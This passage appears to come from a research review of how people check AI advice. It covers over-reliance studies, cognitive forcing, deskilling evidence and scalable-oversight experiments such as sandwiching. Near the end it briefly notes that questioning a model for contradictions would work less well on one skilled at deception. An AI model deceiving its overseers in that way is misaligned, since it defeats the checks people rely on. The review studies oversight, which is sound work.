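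In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, described earlier, showing people explanations and a breakdown of the AI's advice by input type did not help them find mistakes either. They overrode 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8% when they saw only the overall advice.

Non-experts may also struggle to verify an answer because they don't know what a right one looks like. A lay reader, for example, may be unable to tell whether a quoted clinical trial supports a claim about a drug. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives.

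### Recommendations linked to court files

Law students who reviewed debt cases became faster and more accurate with an AI system that quoted the case files. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, a US court can grant a default judgment, which lets the company win without a trial. Court staff first have to check that the company's documents meet the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, they spend about four minutes on each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 of that court's default judgments. They found defects that should have prevented the judgment in 4% of the cases and awards that were too high in 10%.

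The researchers built an assistant that uses the language model GPT-4.1 to check seven requirements, such as whether the company sued within the time limit. The model picks out relevant quotes and tables from the files, and ordinary software discards any that do not appear there. The model then recommends marking the requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, citing the remaining extracts. Reviewers can open the original page to see a quote in context.

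Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. With the assistant, they were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement (a relative gain of 6.0%) and spent 25.9% less time on it, or about 13 seconds less.

Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was 88.4% for unaided students, 92.7% for the assistant alone and 93.7% for students with the assistant. Students could therefore have gained about 4.3 points of their 5.3-point improvement by adopting every recommendation. The remaining one-point difference between students with the assistant and the assistant alone was not statistically significant.

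But they didn't do that. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, although they missed some that unaided students caught. The assistant made roughly 100 mistakes in 1,428 judgments, and students who used it made only about 14 fewer. If they corrected at least half of its mistakes, they must also have rejected at least about 40 correct recommendations.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance here because few requirements were unmet. Someone who marked everything "satisfied" would have been right 93.8% of the time, about as often as students with the assistant. The paper's figures imply that unaided students found 67 of 89 defects and students with the assistant found 75. Unaided students reported about 144 defects that did not exist, against about 76 for students with the assistant. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms.

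The time limit also complicates the comparison. Students had ten minutes per case, and the researchers counted any unfinished requirement as "satisfied", which was usually the right answer. The rule may have raised the overall accuracy of the unaided students, who were slower, while making them look worse at finding defects.

The experiment also can't show how much the quotes contributed, because no group saw the same recommendations without them. But three of the requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment, had the largest accuracy gains and some of the largest time savings. The cost-benefit account predicts this, because a quote saves the most effort when the fact is hard to find.

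Law students are novices, but their training means they know more about legal documents than most people know about the claims they check with AI. Court staff have more experience than the students but less time for each case. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which could show whether reviewers keep checking the assistant's recommendations once they are used to it.

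### Making people think before they accept

Quotes and highlighted routes make checking easier. Cognitive forcing functions instead make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to AI advice and tested three versions:

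- People answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds before the advice appeared.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The analysis covered 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants chose the right one.

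| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing (three versions combined) | 57% | 27% |

With cognitive forcing, people followed 48% of wrong suggestions, down from 64%. Measured against people who had no AI, over-reliance fell from 41 points to 22. But overall accuracy barely changed, because people also used good advice less. Judging from the figures in the table, accuracy on meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. People would still have done better by accepting every suggestion.

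The three versions did not differ significantly. People rated the system as more complex when it used cognitive forcing. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Cognitive forcing mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy demanding thinking. These people also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice. The researchers did not list decision time among their measures, but a 30-second wait for every answer would be a serious drawback in everyday use.

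Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing works by making it harder to rely on the AI. It doesn't necessarily make mistakes easier to find, which may be why it sometimes fails. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods were particularly ineffective for people with a low need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* also reports that people relied less on wrong answers when shown part of an AI's solution than when shown no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better.

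Recent trials with language models give little evidence that answering first makes people more accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a customised version of GPT. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. Answering first may still have protected clinicians from some wrong advice while also making them reject some good advice, which could have left their overall accuracy about the same.

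Clinicians in another trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, seem to have relied on the AI too little. They rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. They listed the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time with AI help and 37.2% without it, but GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time.

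People may also rely less on an AI when they discuss the problem with others. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 students logic puzzles and advice from a simulated chatbot that got 13 right and 6 wrong. All the students first answered alone. Some then used the chatbot individually, while others discussed the puzzle in groups of four, either before or after seeing the chatbot's advice. Groups relied on the chatbot less than individuals did, and discussion improved performance more than the chatbot's advice did. With only six groups, the experiment was too small to show reliably whether groups should talk before or after seeing the advice.

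### Prompts to reflect

A tool can also ask people questions about its answer before they accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers had put a mistake into three of them. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was asked no questions.

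People prompted to identify assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people prompted to consider changes to the plan accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that either prompt was better than none. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they wrongly rejected good drafts.

The paper recommends asking about assumptions, but in one of its analyses, people who identified assumptions had 55% lower odds of a correct judgment than people with no prompts, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. The paper doesn't resolve this contradiction, so its recommendation has little support.

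The prompts did not significantly increase overall workload. People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not make them significantly more accurate. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the questions about assumptions, four preferred the questions about changes and one preferred no prompts. Some said the prompts were annoying or interrupted their thinking.

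Questions that prompt people to reason about a language model's answers may work better. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which such questions made people better at recognising flawed claims.

### Expressions of uncertainty and changing explanations

*Is That Clear?* reports that people may rely less on a language model's answer when the model expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues that tested first-person and impersonal wording with people who looked up medical information using an AI search engine. The search engine expressed uncertainty about some of its wrong answers.

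Such warnings help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they appear more often on the wrong ones. A model that expresses doubt about everything may reduce over-reliance, but it will also make people reject good answers. In the deception transcripts described earlier, the AI's confidence could not have provided a useful warning.

Another approach is to change the explanation according to how much the user trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model gave people with low trust an argument for its answer, and people with high trust an argument for a different answer when it had one. Under-reliance among people with low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance among people with high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. These figures cover only the errors each kind of argument should reduce. Arguments for the AI's answer could also persuade distrustful people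 to accept wrong answers, and counterarguments could lead trusting people to reject right answers.

### Practice with the tool's mistakes

People can learn from experience how far to trust a tool. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received advice from language models and saw the right answer after each question. Within a few rounds, they adjusted how much they relied on a model according to its accuracy.

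But people seemed to learn how often a model was right, not how to recognise mistakes in its advice. This can stop someone from trusting a bad tool, but it helps much less with a good tool that is occasionally wrong. Such learning also depends on quick, clear feedback, which people rarely get when they use a chatbot to check a claim.

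## Do people judge better on their own after using a tool?

A verification tool can affect how people judge claims after they stop using it. It may permanently correct a false belief, teach people a way of checking that works on other claims, or weaken a skill they already had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) recommends using separate comparisons to measure immediate correction, transfer to new claims and change over time. Researchers can ask about the same claim months later to see whether a correction lasted, but to measure skill they need to test people on new claims without the tool.

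### Corrections that last

Some of the best evidence that AI corrections last comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, about eight minutes in total, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. On a 0-to-100 scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. When the researchers recontacted people from the first experiment ten days and two months later, belief had not significantly recovered.

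These figures come from the original paper, which had errors in its data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained extraneous rows. The researchers say that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

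People in these conversations seem to have responded to the AI's evidence, not just its authority. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate or replaced it with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments.

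But people can be moved by evidence without being good at assessing it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026), AI systems argued either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The systems could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the study found that they were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. So people who end up with a correct belief after such a conversation may hold it because the AI argued for it.

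The original study also measured belief in 15 conspiracy theories that people had not necessarily discussed with the AI. Average belief in these fell by about three points and was still lower two months later. Because all 15 theories were false, the drop could reflect either better judgment or just more scepticism of conspiracy theories.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* comes closer to showing a gain in skill. People with conspiratorial views about an assassination attempt on Donald Trump discussed them with an AI system. After a second attempt two months later, they were half as likely as the control participants to believe conspiracy theories about it. An analysis of the conversations suggests that the AI encouraged critical thinking and caution as well as rebutting specific claims. People may have learned to wait for evidence, or they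 may have applied a conclusion about one shooting to a very similar event. Researchers would also need to measure how readily participants accepted surprising but true claims to tell whether their judgment had improved.

### A month of judging news with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested people on new items without the tool. Sixty-seven people completed sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session they judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated. They then discussed these items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

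| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the conversation compared with before it | Up 21.3 points |
| New items straight after AI use, week 4 compared with week 0 | Down 15.3 points |
| Items at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | Down 6.8 points (not significant) |

The drop in accuracy right after AI use was almost entirely on fake items. The trends that Rani and colleagues report imply that accuracy fell by about 26 points on fake items over the four weeks, and by about 3 points on real ones. A greater tendency to call things real can't alone explain this, because it would have made people more accurate on the real items.

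Eighteen of the 67 participants began the month sceptical of the chatbot and became more confident in it. Some of them said it had taught them to identify false information, but average unaided accuracy did not improve, so people's sense of having learned is a poor substitute for a test.

### Did the chatbot erode people's skill?

The paper concludes that persuasive AI systems "undermine long-term independent judgment". That could explain the results, but everyone in the study used the AI, so the study doesn't show how accuracy would have changed without it. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a group without AI would help explain the decline.

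The fake items may have been harder in the later sessions. The researchers had only 49 items for the whole study, and their analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between items. A few unusually convincing fakes in week 4 would produce the pattern they found, with lower accuracy on fake items and little change on real ones.

Fatigue could also explain the drop, because the unaided test came at the end of a 40-minute session, after up to nine rounds of conversation about each of four items. People were presumably tired at the end of the first session too, so their fatigue would have to have grown over the month. It could have, since the novelty had worn off and the final test in weeks 2 and 4 included two extra items from the previous session. Participants earned a bonus for finishing all three sessions, which gave them no extra reason to concentrate on the last few questions.

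Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. The analysis compares the remaining 67 people at each session, so a change in the mix of people can't have caused the decline. But accuracy or motivation may have changed differently in those who stayed than in those who left.

The items at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because people had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. On these items, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. This is compatible with a large loss or none, but any improvement was probably small, unless harder items hid it. Rani and colleagues suggest that people partly recovered between sessions, since accuracy fell less at the start of sessions than at the end. But the two declines differ by only 8.5 points,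 and judging by their margins of error, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The study also can't measure over-reliance on the AI's mistakes, because the researchers removed the six of the original 55 items that the AI misclassified. People who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with a right one kept it in 99%. Following a tool that is always right would also produce high rates like these. Keeping the six items could have shown whether people noticed when the chatbot was arguing for the wrong answer.

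### What a comparison group adds

A better design is the unaided before-and-after test described earlier, with people randomly assigned to practise with an AI or without one. If A stands for the AI group's average unaided accuracy, C for the comparison group's, and 1 and 2 for the first and second tests, the effect of the AI is:

(A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

In the invented results below, both groups start at 70%.

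| AI group at the end | Comparison group at the end | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Fatigue or harder items |
| 60% | 70% | Lost skill or reduced effort |
| 70% | 80% | Less learning from practice |
| 80% | 75% | Learning from the AI |

Rani and colleagues measured a decline in people who used AI, which fits either of the first two rows. The third row matters because practice alone can improve judgment, as it seems to have done for the fact-checking raters described earlier, so people who used AI can fall behind the comparison group without losing any skill.

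Even with a comparison group, a lower score can mean people are trying less hard. Testing them again after a delay and paying them for correct answers would help distinguish this kind of dependence from a loss of ability. Giving different people the same items in different sessions would also keep a batch of hard items from looking like a decline.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) shows why effort matters. In its first experiment, 354 people solved fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant that already had the solutions and would give one to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant did worse on these and were less persistent. They had probably practised less than the others, but they are unlikely to have forgotten how fractions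 work during one short experiment. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so they also had no financial reason to keep trying.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) compared three groups of people solving logic puzzles. One group could get AI help at a low price, one at a higher price, and one had no AI help. When everyone later worked without AI, the groups were about equally accurate, but people in the low-price group took about 112 seconds on average, compared with 92 for those who had never had help. The low-price group also improved least in how fast it earned rewards, although its gap from the no-AI group could be due to chance. All three groups earned rewards faster than they had at the start, so this looks more like slower learning than lost skill.

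Results from other controlled studies conflict on whether AI helps or harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Both experiments measured how well people learned new material, so a lower score means that people learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had.

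Few of these tasks resemble checking the news. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) comes closer, comparing a chatbot, static text and links with a control group in three countries. The chatbot improved discernment immediately, but only by about 0.1 standard deviations, while static text and links had no significant effect on discernment. All three reduced people's willingness to share false claims by about the same amount.

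### Doctors after AI

The evidence most often cited for deskilling comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspected ones on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the next three months, the share was 22.4% in colonoscopies performed without AI. The six-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

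The change may have causes other than AI. The study had no comparison group, so differences in the patients or the season could account for part of it. Doctors were also using AI for some patients and not others during the second period, so the unaided colonoscopies may have differed from those in the first period.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

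| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, they still found growths more often than at the start, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for changes in the patients and other factors. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues therefore found neither lasting learning nor loss of skill.

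The studies may not conflict. In Norway, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds for experienced doctors (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, they were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89). A modest decline would be compatible with both results, although the studies counted different kinds of growth. If the results do differ, doctors may become less vigilant while they are used to having AI and recover once it is gone. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work during a period when doctors also had AI for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after AI was removed.

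Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI, and Pedersen and colleagues had no separate group that worked without it throughout. Inexperienced doctors may also have improved over the two years by doing more colonoscopies, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Both studies are indirect evidence about non-experts, because someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar medical claim may have little ability to check it that they could lose, unlike a specialist who has done a thousand colonoscopies.

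### Questions instead of answers

A tool might teach people more if it asked them what to look for and let them judge for themselves. Rani and colleagues found some support for this in their transcripts. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions, such as which details they could verify, were better at spotting new fakes afterwards (correlation 0.29), while those whose chatbot asked how confident they were did worse (correlation −0.42).

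These correlations are exploratory. The researchers used another language model to look for 21 conversational strategies, then tested whether they correlated with accuracy before, during and after AI use. That allows up to 63 correlations, and about three would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance if none of the strategies mattered.

Accurate people may also have prompted more questions from the chatbot, because it tried to persuade people who were wrong and reinforced the views of those who were right. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy at the start of sessions, before that day's conversation. Rani and colleagues suggest that the questions helped people learn between sessions, but people who already reasoned well may just have had different conversations.

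Two studies of other tasks have the same problem, because participants chose how to use the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that in trials with 1,222 people, AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, and the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, people who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. People who ask for hints may be more interested in learning, and might have done better whatever the assistant gave them.

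A fair experiment would randomly assign people to a tool that gives answers or one that asks questions, then test both groups without either tool. Rani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged logical arguments more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions. But they had the AI's questions in front of them, so their accuracy does not show how well they could judge arguments alone.

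*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment that can answer part of this question. People practised fraction problems without AI, with an ordinary AI assistant, or with an assistant and feedback meant to make them think about their own learning. Others received a reward, with or without the feedback. Everyone who had the assistant knew they would later be tested without it, whereas in the earlier fractions experiment this came as a surprise. People who got the feedback handed the work to the assistant less often. But the assistant still gave answers instead of asking questions, so the effect of teaching by questions needs a separate test.

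## Can non-experts find an AI system's errors by questioning it or researching its answers?

Someone who doubts an AI system's answer can ask it follow-up questions or look for evidence elsewhere. Scalable oversight depends on whether such checks work for people who couldn't have answered the question themselves. If AI systems come to know more than any human expert, everyone will be in that position.

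### Sandwiching

To test an oversight method, researchers need people who can't tell which of a model's answers are right, but the researchers themselves must know. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, meets both conditions. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the results only at the end. If the non-experts do about as well as experts would have done with the same model, the method may also work on tasks that no expert can judge.

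Cotra asked, as an example, whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software. Non-experts guide a model that writes a program's requirements, and experts then evaluate how close the result comes to what the non-experts wanted.

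*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of sandwiching, in a simplified form. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of expert judges. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and others from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

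| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model were about ten points more accurate than the best result from the model alone. Their notes show that on exam questions, they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. They also asked whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation each time so that an early mistake would not affect later replies. On story questions, they asked for quotations and then searched the text for them.

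The human scores come from only four people per task. Each task had five participants, but the researchers dropped one from each because that person did better unaided than the model (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories). Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which would not be possible for people overseeing a more capable system. This feedback probably taught them little, since their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the work.

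The model also made people too sure of themselves. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from this test. On exam questions, participants whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and those whose final answer was wrong had sent 5.6. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If longer questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, the participants who were right would probably have sent more messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

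This strategy can raise accuracy. On a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows 40 answers and guesses the other 60 would score about 55% alone.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on the 40 questions the person knows | 30 | 39 |
| Model right on the other 60 | 36 | 48 |
| Model alone | 66% | 87% |
| Person who answers what they know and otherwise defers | 76% | 88% |

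With the older model, the results look much like those on the exam questions, although this person never assesses any of the model's answers. If the person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and the model is right on a share m of those, the person's gain over the model is k(1 − m). The gain is ten points with the older model and one point with the newer one, and it disappears once the model is right on every question the person can answer. But the newer model still makes 12 errors on the questions the person can't answer, and the person accepts all of them.

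This strategy is sensible for everyday use, but it fails as a method of oversight because it can only catch errors that the person could have caught unaided.

The evidence that Bowman's participants used this strategy is indirect. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, regardless of how useful the conversations were. The strategy also can't easily explain the results on story questions, where conversation length had no relationship with accuracy. Participants hadn't read the stories, so they had little knowledge of their own to rely on, but they still beat the model by ten points. Searching a story for a quotation is a real check that takes little effort, like tracing a highlighted route through a maze.

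### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues next ran an experiment on subjects that few people know anything about. Each of 192 online participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They couldn't use the web, but their instructions included the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had found helpful. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

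Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by adopting the model's original answer every time.

The paper reports 72 cases in which a participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model got wrong, so they were right on 37.5% of these questions, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The same figures imply that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model got right.

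Some of those 72 successes had little to do with finding an error. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, participants had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant, learned nothing useful, already known the answer or broken the rules by asking someone or something else. In the remaining 40, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Participants therefore exposed about a fifth of the errors by questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work less well on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

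Half of the participants first read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both answers. Their final answers were 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned analyses found no overall benefit. An exploratory (unplanned) analysis found that these participants were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), with no corresponding loss when it was right. If there was no loss, the overall four-point difference implies a gain of about 16 points on the model's errors. That would be a large benefit, but a planned test would need to confirm it, especially since opposing arguments did not make people significantly more accurate in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

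The researchers also told half of the participants that they could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their questioning became at least ten points more accurate. The offer made no difference to their answers. Nobody earned the bonus, though one person's long conversations helped GPT-3.5 reach 84.9% on similar questions, up from 75%. The extra steps in those conversations seem to have given the model more chances to correct itself.

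### Twenty minutes of research per question

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

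Half of the participants also got six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For one Lojban sentence, these included questions about the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options. A separate group of ten people did the research without AI help.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
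| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI | 73% | 12 points |

People who had GPT-4's answers and spent hours on research did about as well as they would have by adopting every answer unread. The research questions did not help them reject wrong answers and made them slightly less confident in right ones. This is weak evidence against guided research in general, because subject experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert, and a better model might write better ones.

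The unaided group had only ten people, too few to show that GPT-4's answers were worthless. Its average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%, and its members were recruited separately rather than assigned at random. Its scores varied much more than those of the other two groups. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores in the other two groups may have clustered around GPT-4's because people mostly followed its answers. Following an adviser that is right 75% of the time would raise weak researchers' scores and lower those of strong ones.

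Participants who were paid for accuracy scored only slightly higher. The last 39 participants earned an extra $15 for each right answer, on top of $17.50 per question. They scored 74% to 75%, compared with 72% to 74% for the earlier participants, and few of them researched for longer than 20 minutes, though they were allowed to. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time and didn't randomly assign the bonus, so this is a poor test of its effect. Higher pay did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments, where people could easily see mistakes if they looked harder, but it can't help non-experts recognise a mistake in surgical advice.

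### Confirmation bias

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them than before, even when the answers were wrong. This happened whether or not they were paid for accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what they already believe. Automation bias leads people to skip checks on a machine's advice, whereas confirmation bias can affect any belief and distorts the checking itself. Someone who spends 20 minutes on research may still search for the terms in the AI's explanation and count every match as support. Remedies that only make people spend more effort may therefore do little to reduce this bias.

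Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers after checking them, so rising confidence in wrong answers is a bad sign. Suppose an AI's explanation contains five claims, which are all true if its answer is right and include one false claim if it is wrong. A person who is 75% confident in the answer checks three of the claims. If the answer is wrong, they have a 60% chance of checking the false claim, which should lower their confidence to zero. If they find nothing wrong, their confidence should rise to 88%, because 75 / (75 + 25 × 0.4) = 0.88. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 35%. If they always overlook the false claim or explain it away, it rises to 88% instead.

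So participants misjudged the evidence, but not necessarily because of what they already believed. GPT-4 may have made its mistakes on questions where web pages are misleading or hard for a lay person to understand, and someone who had never seen its answer might have made the same mistakes. There were only 12 such questions, so a few misleading ones could have strongly affected the result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to read an AI argument for one of two options, then testing whether each group's research moved it towards the option it had read an argument for.

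### Searching the web to check the news

Web research can increase belief in falsehoods even when no AI has suggested an answer. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge recent news articles in five experiments. Professional fact-checkers supplied the correct ratings. Two experiments compared people who searched online with people who did not, and the other three compared the same people's judgments before and after searching. The table shows how searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true and, in the last column, discernment.

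| Experiment | True articles | False or misleading articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +7.2 points | +5.7 points | +1.5 points |
| 2. Same people | +2.1 points | +7.1 points | −5.0 points |
| 3. Same people, months after publication | +4.7 points | +6.6 points | −1.9 points |
| 4. Same people, COVID-19 articles | +3.0 points | +6.7 points | −3.7 points |
| 5. Separate groups, Google search required | +15.0 points | +10.7 points | +4.3 points |

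Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. Its effect on people's ability to tell true articles from false ones was small and inconsistent, so searching seems to have made people more believing in general. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their rating to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their rating to false.

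The quality of the search results probably explains much of this. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. People's search terms affected their results. When they pasted in a false article's headline or address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches that included "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of the others did.

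Searching for an AI's phrases could have a similar effect if other pages repeat the same mistake. Aslett and colleagues also found no significant evidence that poor search results were more persuasive when an article matched people's politics. This counts somewhat against confirmation bias as the explanation for their results, and makes misleading evidence a more plausible explanation for Recchia and colleagues' results.

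Searching helps on some topics. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching the internet, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had not found the videos very credible to begin with, and searches on a heavily reported subject may be more likely to find good sources.

### Evaluators who already know the model's answer

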